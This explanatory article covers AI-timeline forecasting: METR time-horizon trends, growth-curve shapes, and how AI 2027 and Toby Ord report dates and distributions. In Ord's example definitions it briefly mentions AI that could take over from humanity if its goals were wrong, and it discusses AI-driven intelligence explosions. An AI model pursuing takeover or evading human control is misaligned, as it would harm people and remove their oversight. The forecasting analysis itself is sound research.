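# Forecasting the arrival of transformative AI with several weighted growth models: weights, residuals, intervals and calibration

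## What is being forecast and how AI progress is measured

Transformative AI means artificial intelligence whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Governments, companies and researchers would plan differently if they knew when to expect it, and a handful of research groups now try to forecast the date with quantitative models. In most of these models, the forecaster extrapolates a measure of AI capability to estimate when it will reach a level that seems sufficient for transformative AI. Forecasters disagree about which measure to use, how it will grow and what level is sufficient, so some of them run several models, give each one a weight, and publish a probability distribution over possible years.

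### From transformative AI to a defined milestone

"Comparable to the industrial revolution" is too loose a description of transformative AI to forecast, because two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether it had arrived. Forecasters therefore predict a milestone, an event defined tightly enough that people who disagree about AI in general could still agree on whether it has happened. The choice of milestone affects the forecast date. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview about the April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, the interviewer asked Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, why superhuman AI would come so soon. Lifland first asked which kind of superhuman AI the interviewer meant, because the answer depended on it.

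In *Timelines Forecast*, the numerical supplement to that scenario, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) chose a milestone called Superhuman Coder, an AI that can do all the coding of an AI company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply. Under the full definition, the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent would on average finish AI research coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. These tasks include writing the code for an experiment but not deciding which experiment to run.

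The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has since moved to a milestone called Automated Coder. An AI meets it if the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland considers it similar to Superhuman Coder but somewhat less demanding. The definition is easier to grasp than Superhuman Coder's thirtyfold multiples, but it depends on a choice that no company is likely to face, so outsiders would have to infer that the milestone had been reached.

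The two milestones mark the point at which AI takes over programming inside AI companies, not the arrival of transformative AI. The forecasters expect AI research to speed up considerably from there, and a separate "takeoff" model estimates how long it takes to get from automated coding to broader abilities. Lifland and Jurkovic exclude catastrophes, supply disruptions and deliberate slowdowns from their forecast, and the AI Futures Project now forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. A reader who expects governments to intervene has reason to expect later dates than these.

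### Probabilities over dates

A forecaster who is unsure when a milestone will arrive can assign a probability to each year. The sum of these probabilities up to a given year is the cumulative probability that the milestone arrives by then. For one member of the AI Futures Project, the group's model gave Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. The forecaster found this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. The remaining 20% covers dates after January 2035 and the possibility that the milestone never arrives.

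Quantiles give the same information in reverse, as the date by which the milestone will arrive with a given probability. The median is the 50% quantile, and an 80% interval normally runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile. In April 2025 Lifland's median for Superhuman Coder was 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to some time after 2050. Lifland therefore gave it about a 10% chance of arriving by 2026, a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and more than a 10% chance of not arriving by 2050.

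That interval extends four years before the median and more than twenty years after it. Forecasts of AI milestones often have this shape because the event cannot happen earlier than today, while unforeseen obstacles could delay it for decades. The most likely single year therefore tends to come before the median. In all the model-based forecasts that Lifland and Jurkovic published, 2027 was among the most likely years, but their own final medians were 2030 and 2028. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch had a combined median of 2033.

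### METR's time horizon

To extend a trend in AI progress, a forecaster needs a measure that works for both old and new models. Most benchmarks are either too hard for the models of 2019 or so easy that today's models get full marks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed human experts on software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the time human experts need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's o3 this was around 110 minutes.

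METR gets from raw results to a trend in two steps. First it runs each AI model several times on each task and marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. It then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length. METR set out the formula in a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions. Rearranged, it is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, where p is 0.8, is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than h. METR estimated h at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, then its top-scoring model. If β were 0.6, a value chosen for illustration, the model would have a 50% chance of success on a 12-hour task and about a 30% chance on a 48-hour task,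 but would reach 80% only on tasks of about 1.2 hours or less.

In the second step, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals, and the slope gives their length. A slope of 1.7 doublings a year is a doubling time of about seven months, which is roughly what Kwa and colleagues found for the period since 2019. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, the long-run doubling time changed only from 195.8 to 196.5 days. The line is steeper for recent models. Even on the old tasks, the doubling time for models released since 2023 was about 165 days.

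Forecasters must judge which part of the trend line to extend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a forecast from January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. At the long-run pace of slightly under two doublings a year, the record would be somewhat below 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra suspected that progress had sped up and raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20% quantile of about 15 hours and an 80% quantile of about 40.

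An AI model's "time horizon" measures the length of tasks it can complete by how long they take people, not by how long the AI can work unattended. AI agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds on about half of attempts at two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from skilled contractors who are new to the project, and an engineer who already knew the code would often need less time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria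 that a program can check.

Equal steps on the time-horizon scale are not equally hard for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty for AI barely rose between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30 minutes. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one far more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Part of the past trend may have come from easy progress across the 2-to-30-minute range.

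By the spring of 2026 the tasks were becoming too short to measure the best models. None of the roughly 230 tasks took a human more than 30 hours, and in May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR published a new version of the task set on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), it adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the time horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months.

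Models did less well on open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters for forecasting because the time-horizon trend is based on tasks that a computer can grade, and engineers at AI companies also do a good deal of work that can't be graded that way.

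### Three other measures

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index can therefore still measure progress when any one benchmark no longer distinguishes between models. In its 2026 update, the AI Futures Project put the leading models at 161 points, rising by 15 points a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays a METR finding that Anthropic's progress on the index since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as before.

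Effective compute is the computation used to train a model, multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same capability with half the computation, a training run of the same size that uses it has twice the effective compute. Judging whether capability is the same requires a separate measure, such as the ECI. In the AI Futures Project's model, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed number of ECI points.

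Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so forecasters track the growth of uplift minus 1. Uplift is more closely related to the Automated Coder milestone than benchmark scores are, but it is harder to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because enthusiastic AI users were less likely to take part. However, Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 gave answers that averaged 4.

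### The three parts of a trajectory forecast

A trajectory model is a rule for extrapolating one of these measures until it reaches the milestone. Its inputs are the measure's current value, how fast the measure grows, and the level that counts as the milestone, and any one of these can be wrong even if the other two are right.

The AI Futures Project's simplest model calculates the time until Automated Coder from three estimates. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, estimated that present coding uplift is 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that uplift at Automated Coder will be 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. With the other estimates unchanged, a present uplift of 1.2 lengthens the wait to 33 months, and a doubling time of 3.5 months shortens it to 15. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32,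 the median in the group's full model, adds less than four months.

The required level is the most uncertain part of a forecast based on time horizons. Lifland and Jurkovic agreed on what METR measured, and both started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. But Jurkovic thought a Superhuman Coder would need a horizon of about 1.5 months, while Lifland thought it would need one of ten years. At 2,000 working hours a year, Jurkovic's figure requires 10 doublings and Lifland's requires 16. At a constant pace, 10 doublings take a little under four years and 16 take just over six. The AI Futures Project cites this uncertainty as a main reason it now puts the most weight on uplift.

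An estimate can also be wrong about the starting point but nearly right about the growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about human task times and found that the horizons could shift considerably while the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A mistake that multiplies every horizon by the same factor changes the level of the trend but not its doubling time.

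Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors introduced weighted combinations to this field. It weighted several guesses, most of them based on comparisons with biology, about how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI. Epoch AI later reviewed timeline models published by others and gave them weights. *AI 2027* came with two models in April 2025, one extending the time-horizon trend and one starting from a benchmark of AI research tasks, and each forecaster then chose a final distribution by judgment. The AI Futures Model replaced them in December 2025. At first it used only time horizons to locate Automated Coder. The 2026 update added coding uplift and the revenue of the leading AI company, and each forecaster now assigns explicit weights to the three methods.

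## A single date and a probability distribution

Running several models and weighting them gives a probability for every year, but the public usually hears one number. "The forecast" can mean at least five things. Three of them summarize the distribution. The mode is the most likely year, the median is the date by which the probability of arrival reaches 50%, and the mean is the average of the possible dates, weighted by probability. The fourth is the date an author chose for a scenario, and the fifth is the distribution itself. A reader can calculate the mode, median and mean from the distribution, but not the scenario's date.

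### Mode, median and mean

Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 shows how far a single date and a probability distribution can differ. The forecast was for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the AI Futures Project calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

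Even the mode depends on how one divides time. The same distribution put 28% on the current American presidential term, 35% on the next and 13% on the one after, so the next term was the most likely, even though the most likely single year fell in the current one.

The mean is of little use for these forecasts. A few percent of probability on the 22nd century can shift it by several years, and any chance that the milestone never arrives makes it infinite. The table of past forecasts in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives modes and medians but no means.

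All three summaries do worse when a distribution has two peaks. A forecaster might think that either today's methods will soon be enough or the field needs a new idea that will take decades, and so put 49% on the years 2027 to 2029, 49% on 2044 to 2046, and spread the last 2% evenly over the fourteen years between. The mean and the median both fall at the end of 2036, although the chance of arrival in 2036 is only about 1 in 700. If the forecaster then moves five percentage points from the late peak to the early one, the mean moves ten months earlier, but the median moves more than seven years earlier, to October 2029. Combining two models that disagree strongly may produce a distribution like this.

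The gap between two median dates can also differ from the median time between the events. Lifland told AXRP that the medians for Automated Coder and TED-AI were about three years apart, but that the median time between the two milestones was about 1.25 years. The wait for Automated Coder and the wait from then until TED-AI both have long tails, and when two such waits are added, the median of the total is longer than the sum of the medians.

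The best summary depends on how errors are penalised. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argued that anyone who asks for a single value must either name the summary they want or fix the scoring rule in advance. The mean is best if the penalty is the square of the error, and the median is best if it is the size of the error. The mode is best under an all-or-nothing penalty, as Heinrich-Mertsching (2021) explains in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*. That works for calendar years, which can be counted. For a date that varies continuously, Dearborn and Frongillo (2018) proved in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* that no scoring rule reliably rewards an honest report of the mode, even indirectly. The Bank of England avoided the choice in its 2019 Inflation Report by publishing the mean, median and mode.

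Preparing for AI too early and preparing too late are rarely equally harmful. Suppose that each year late does nine times as much harm as each year early. The date with the lowest expected harm is then the 10% quantile, because 1 / (1 + 9) is 0.1. In Kokotajlo's distribution that is 2027, three years before the median.

### The argument for broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should have "broad timelines", a distribution covering all the dates they find credible, rather than short or long timelines. His premises are that the uncertainty spans many years, that the best actions differ across those years, and that a single date hides these differences. It follows that forecasters should publish the distribution and planners should use it.

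Ord supports the first premise by pointing out that well-informed people still disagree. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses" would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Ege Erdil, then known for long timelines, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Many individual forecasters are also unsure. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval of three to a hundred years away.

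Later evidence has narrowed some of these distributions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Such a system is roughly one that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. But they gave TED-AI only a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, so even they left at least a 35% probability for 2028 or later. Ord's premise still holds, but the evidence no longer supports treating 2027 and 2040 as similarly uncertain guesses.

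Some of the breadth may come from uncertainty about what counts as transformative AI. Ord describes it by example: AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, that has made half of people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. One commenter objected that these might happen years apart, since AI might automate most paid work while still lacking some abilities it would need to take over. On this view, a careful forecaster would need three separate distributions, each partly dependent on the others.

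Another commenter thought the gap would be short. If AI had put half of people out of work and doubled the rate of technological progress, thinking about new AI algorithms would probably be going at least 100 times faster than now. Ten years of that thinking would take about five weeks, and after another month to train a model on the results, vastly superhuman AI might follow. A third commenter doubted this, because researchers could use up the easier discoveries and then have to wait for better chips. They disagree about how AI would progress after it takes over research, and a survey of opinion can't settle that question.

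Ord replied that the vague definition is useful because planners need to know how long they have to influence the outcome, and a precise milestone can miss that. For example, a forecaster asked when 99% of remote jobs will be automated has to worry about the last 1%, which people might keep doing for legal reasons. This is a fair defence of using the definition for planning, but not of putting all three events on one curve. The AI Futures Project publishes separate distributions for Automated Coder, TED-AI and superintelligence, so readers can see how much of the uncertainty belongs to each.

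The second premise is that different dates call for different actions. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the American president, the leading companies and the main technologies will probably be the same as today. By 2035, China may have built a strong chip industry of its own, and unemployment may have changed public opinion about AI. A later date also makes slow projects worthwhile. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 1 in 5, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

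Some people who share Ord's uncertainty still think most effort should go to early dates. They argue that early arrival is more dangerous, that fewer people are prepared for it, and that work designed for it will mostly remain useful if AI comes later. If the last claim were true of all work, planners could prepare for an early date and ignore the rest of the distribution. But it is more plausible for testing today's AI systems than for founding a research field or training students, which may achieve little within three years and a great deal within fifteen.

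The two-peaked example shows why the third premise matters. Suppose an eight-year research programme is worth 10 points if it finishes before AI arrives and nothing otherwise, while a quick project is worth 6 points either way. A planner who hears only "the end of 2036" will choose the programme and expect 10 points. But the programme's expected value is about 5, so the quick project is better.

However, a planner with one deadline doesn't need the whole distribution. Ord's calculation about the book uses a single probability, the chance of arrival within five years. Publishing a distribution is useful because readers have different deadlines and stakes, and each can take the probability they need from it. But Ord worries that a minister who learns that many dates are credible will plan only for the convenient one.

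### The year in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project published both a distribution and a scenario, and far more people noticed the year in the scenario's title. When the team began its first draft in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence was 2027. By publication in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, but the team kept 2027. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the story to make it more engaging, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and that changing the date would have been annoying. He suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a 20% chance of things going that fast or faster.

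A detailed story also tends to leave out surprises. On AXRP, Lifland gave the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. It has about a 52% chance of happening within two years, but an author who writes down the most likely outcome for each month will never include it. If the omitted surprises are delays, the story's date is too early. Lifland thinks the team should perhaps have included more surprises, although critics would then have had more unlikely events to object to.

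Many readers took 2027 as the forecast. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note to the foreword of *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Two months later, after the group released its new model, the Irish Examiner reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom" (*AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*). TechCentral.ie wrote that the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "rather than in 2027".

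These reports compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a different statistic from the later one. The AI Futures Project found the same mistake in the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror. Some of them used the date the new model produced when every parameter was set to its median, which can differ considerably from the median of the model's simulations. They also attributed that date to Kokotajlo, although the website was showing results for Lifland's parameters. Comparing the same statistic in both forecasts would have shown that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, while the most likely year hardly changed.

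The newspapers were careless, but the group had made the error easy to make. It concedes that it did not report its old medians or its new mode very prominently, and Lifland accepts that the title helped to focus attention on the year. The subtitle of the November 2026 update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", again puts a single year above a set of probabilities.

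### What a concrete date does better

The scenario reached people a probability curve would not have reached. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Vice President JD Vance read it. Lifland told AXRP that a scenario feels more real than an abstract argument and that readers are more likely to finish it. A scenario also gives critics specific events to dispute, although Lifland was disappointed that other people wrote so few good alternatives.

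A distribution is harder to explain than a single date. One of Ord's readers told friends that AI might transform the world "between 2030 and 2040", but they found this vague and unhelpful. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Another reader proposed giving the 25% quantile, the median and the 75% quantile, since American universities already publish the range of the middle half of their students' test scores. Either approach would preserve much more of the forecast than a single year does.

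A concrete prediction is also easier to prove wrong. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that "sticking our necks out" would let people judge years later who had been right, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) began checking within a year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for naming a date but doubts the date. It also asks for a more precise milestone and for predictions about what should happen before it is reached.

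By contrast, almost no outcome can show that a wide distribution was wrong. Kokotajlo's early 2026 distribution would be consistent with TED-AI arriving in 2028, 2035 or 2050, and it gave at least a 10% chance to arrival after 2050. A forecaster could also widen the interval every year, and so never have to admit a mistake.

The remedy is to attach probabilities to things that people can measure sooner. In August 2026, even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model distributions gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Lifland and colleagues then derived a factor of 1.7 from a METR report on Anthropic. They concluded that the model had been wrong, began looking for the cause and moved their forecasts earlier. METR's underlying estimate of a twofold speed-up was rough, and METR would not have been surprised by anything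 from 1.3 to 3. Still, Lifland and colleagues had a reason to revise their distribution within three months, long before the milestone could arrive.

### The condition attached to a forecast

Two people who agree about AI can still publish different distributions for the same milestone if only one of them allows for governments slowing development. Until the summer of 2026, readers could not tell whether the AI Futures Project's forecasts allowed for this. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but the forecasters had not thought much about the question, and some were explicitly assuming no such slowdowns. In August the project acknowledged this and chose to condition its forecasts on progress "as fast as is technically feasible", which it considers more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are.

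A reader who wants to predict what will happen has to add a guess about the chance of a slowdown. The forecaster who lowered the model's figure for Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60% was assuming no slowdown. If a reader thinks there is a 30% chance of a serious slowdown, which would cut the chance of arrival by then to 20%, the reader's overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. This moves the reader's median past January 2030, even though the reader accepts the forecaster's beliefs about the technology.

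The condition also explains why the group's titles appear to contradict each other. Its 2026 sequel, *AI 2040*, is partly a proposal. According to Axios, it calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open, and spreading power across more companies and countries. A reader who took the years in both titles as forecasts would think the group now expected superintelligence thirteen years later than before.

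Lifland and colleagues attach a similar condition to their November forecast, which assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". In the same post, they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments and companies do as they ask and no Superhuman AI Researcher appears in 2027, the outcome will not have tested the forecast, because its condition will not have been met.

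## Growth curves that fit the same data and give different dates

Two forecasters can agree on today's time horizon, its current doubling time and the horizon an AI would need to take over coding, and still get dates more than ten years apart if they disagree about how the doubling time will change. If the horizon needed is ten years of human work, a calculation from the starting figures of the April 2025 *AI 2027* forecast gives a date in 2028 when each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 2039 when each takes 10% more. After the first year, the time horizons on the two curves differ by only half an hour.

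### Five shapes

These curves are easiest to compare on a graph of the logarithm of the horizon, L, against time, t. With logarithms to base 2, each step up the scale is one doubling. Forecasters have mainly tried five shapes:

- Linear: L = a + bt. The doubling time never changes, so the horizon itself grows exponentially.
- Quadratic: L = a + bt + ct². If c is positive, the number of doublings per year rises by the same amount every year.
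- Power law: L = a + bt^k. Growth speeds up if k is above 1 and slows down if k is below 1.
- Saturating: L follows an S-curve and levels off at a ceiling.
- Hyperbolic: the horizon goes to infinity on a particular date.

The quadratic and hyperbolic curves are both superexponential, but only the hyperbolic one ever reaches infinity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the equation economists usually borrow for AI progress obscures this difference. It makes the speed of improvement proportional to capability raised to some power, and any power above 1 sends capability to infinity in a finite time. In other equations, the growth rate can keep rising without this happening. If a measure grows by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, it grows roughly as e^(0.05t²). The logarithm of that is a quadratic, so the measure stays finite on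 every date.

METR uses the straight line. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that exponential growth fitted much better than either a hyperbola or linear growth in the horizon. It rejected the S-curve because it had seen no slowdown, and because the left half of an S-curve looks like an exponential. A forecaster who fits an S-curve to only the left half can get very different ceilings from small changes in the data.

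Since then, the data have looked more like two straight lines than one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes METR's estimates of the doubling time as 196 days for 2019 to 2025 (95% interval 162 to 223) and 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161). These estimates suggest a speed-up, although their intervals nearly overlap and both include the recent models. The speed-up could be a single switch to a faster exponential, or the early part of a curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking.

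It could also come partly from the scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, so the same progress is exponential on that measure. METR's scale is human working time, and Nguyen and Fithian found the easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Models crossed it between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and April 2025, when o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. But beyond 30 minutes, difficulty does rise almost in step with the logarithm of human time, so the easy stretch can't explain the fast growth since o3.

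### The rule in *AI 2027*

Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for three versions of the time-horizon trend and gave each a probability. Each doubling could take as long as the last, 10% less time or 10% more. Let T be the length of the first doubling, and r the length of each doubling divided by the length of the one before. The second doubling then takes rT, the third r²T, and so on. The total time for n doublings is the sum of this series:

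T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If r is exactly 1, the total is simply nT.

The forecast started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, with T at 4.5 months. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is 9.4 doublings away from 15 minutes. Ten years of work is 20,000 hours, or 16.3 doublings away.

| Each doubling takes | Time to a one-month horizon | Time to a ten-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last (r = 0.9) | 28 months (July 2027) | 37 months (April 2028) |
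| The same time (r = 1) | 42 months (September 2028) | 73 months (April 2031) |
| 10% more time than the last (r = 1.1) | 65 months (August 2030) | 168 months (early 2039) |

The curve's shape affects the date more when the target is further away. Raising the target from one month to ten years delays the date by only nine months if doublings get shorter, but by more than eight years if they get longer. The difference between Jurkovic's target of about a month and a half and Lifland's of ten years hardly affects the date on the first curve, but affects it more than anything else on the third.

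Disagreements about the shape of the growth curve and the required horizon can also offset each other. A forecaster who expects exponential growth and thinks a one-month horizon is enough would predict arrival in 42 months, while one who expects superexponential growth and thinks a ten-year horizon is needed would predict it in 37 months.

Early data does little to separate the curves. After 12 months they give horizons of 115, 95 and 84 minutes, so the highest is only 1.4 times the lowest. Individual AI models differ by more than that. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR puts the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2 at about 5.9 hours and that of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and added both to its chart in the same month. After two years the curves give 38, 10 and 5.6 hours, which a forecaster could tell apart. But if the fastest curve is right, that would leave only a few months' warning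 before the horizon reaches one month.

The table leaves out the forecast's other adjustments. Lifland and Jurkovic added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies' internal models are better than the ones they release. They also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research, so even their "exponential" version grows faster than exponentially in calendar time. Their 80% interval for the first doubling time ran from 2.5 to 9 months, and a value of 9 would double every wait in the table.

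### The date of an infinite horizon

When r is 0.9, rⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total time can never exceed T / (1 − r). With T at 4.5 months, this limit is 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months. The curve passes every finite horizon before December 2028, when it becomes infinite.

A computational physicist who examined the forecast's code in 2025 objected that this date depends on neither the starting horizon nor the target. If the horizon in March 2025 had been 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the formula would still give a horizon of one month, or even a trillion years, within 45 months.

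Lifland and his colleagues replied that a curve starting from a shorter horizon should start with a longer doubling time, because doubling time depends on how capable AI already is rather than on the date. If their curve is extended back from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling takes about 16 years, and the absurd result disappears. This is a good answer to the nanosecond example, but it doesn't justify making each doubling 10% shorter than the last. The April 2025 forecast used that figure in every superexponential simulation. At 5%, the date of the infinite horizon moves from December 2028 to September 2032.

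The forecasters argue separately that the horizon must eventually become infinite. If an AI is better than people at coding tasks of every length, its success rate never falls below 80%, so its horizon is infinite. If a finite amount of effective compute is enough to build such an AI, the curve has to reach infinity at a finite point, which an exponential never does. They also argue that long tasks depend mostly on planning, breaking a problem into parts and noticing mistakes. These skills carry over between projects, so going from a 1,000-year horizon to a 2,000-year one should take less new ability than going from one minute to two.

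In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo defended the idea with a simple model. A person's work on a task improves steadily, while an AI's starts out better but improves more slowly. The AI's horizon is the time the person takes to catch up. If the AI starts one point ahead and gains 0.9 points an hour while the person gains one, the person catches up after 10 hours. At 0.95 points an hour it takes 20 hours, and at 0.975 it takes 40. If the AI also gains one point an hour, the person never catches up.

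If the AI's hourly gain rises by a fixed amount each month, the gap reaches zero on a finite date and the horizon becomes infinite, with each doubling of the horizon taking half as long as the one before. If the gap instead shrinks by a fixed percentage each month, the horizon grows exponentially and never becomes infinite. Kokotajlo's model gives an infinite horizon a meaning, but the forecaster still has to assume one kind of progress or the other.

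A physicist in the same discussion replied that AI could be superhuman without an infinite horizon. An engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career writing software does so for ten years, so an AI with a ten-year horizon could already do more than any one person. Chess programs are far better than grandmasters but can't solve infinitely long puzzles. On this view, the horizon could keep growing exponentially, to a hundred years and then a thousand, long after AI had overtaken people. Kokotajlo accepted that exponential growth with a lower target was reasonable, and the group's model lets users choose it.

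Another reader defended the idea of an infinite horizon by comparing people with mice. People easily do things that a mouse could not do in any amount of time, and a future AI might be as far ahead of people. Ord also thinks an infinite horizon is possible, but considers it less important. He compares it to an engineer's "mean time between failures", which becomes infinite when a machine is perfectly reliable. An AI with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kind of task METR sets, but it might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person does to learn something new.

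Ord is more doubtful that AI improving AI could drive overall capability to infinity. For that to happen, each round of improvement would have to be shorter than the last, with the length of a round falling quickly towards zero. Rewriting the software tools around a model takes seconds, but developing better training methods takes months and developing new chip-making machines takes decades. If rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, growth might be superexponential for a while, settle into a faster exponential and later level off. A hyperbola could then fit the superexponential period well and still wrongly predict that growth goes to infinity.

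The argument from infinity shows at most that the curve bends somewhere above today's horizons, but the forecast date depends on where. Lifland guesses that the bend becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months. The task set METR used until November 2026 had no task that took a person more than 30 hours, so the fits published before then could not test his guess.

### Four curves fitted to METR's results

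*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, fitted several curves to METR's data. It used a method from educational testing to estimate the horizons and their trend together, whereas METR estimates them in two steps. Each AI model has an ability and each task has a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on both. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs for the task, but two tasks that take the same time can differ in difficulty. Ability rises with release date along a curve that the analyst chooses.

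The analysis was Bayesian, meaning that it began with a range of plausible values for each unknown and used the data to narrow it. The linear, quadratic, power-law and saturating curves did about equally well. On a standard estimate of how well each would predict results it had not seen, they differed by at most about six points, and their predicted success rates were almost equally accurate. But they gave very different dates for two 50% horizons:

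| Shape of ability over time | One-month horizon: mean (95% range) | 125-year horizon: mean (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

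The 125-year target matters because Lifland estimated that an Automated Coder would need that horizon, though at 80% reliability rather than 50%. For that target, the quadratic curve's mean date comes a year and a half before the linear curve's 95% range begins. Each range covers only the uncertainty that remains after the forecaster has chosen a shape, and leaves out the uncertainty about which shape to choose.

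The analyst also tried a curve in which the horizon becomes infinite on an unknown date. METR's results barely changed the range of dates the analyst had started with, so they contained almost no information about when that might happen, and the 45-month limit in the *AI 2027* rule came entirely from the forecasters' assumptions. The results were more informative about a slowdown, because the power-law fit favoured growth that speeds up, which counts against the version in which each doubling takes longer than the last.

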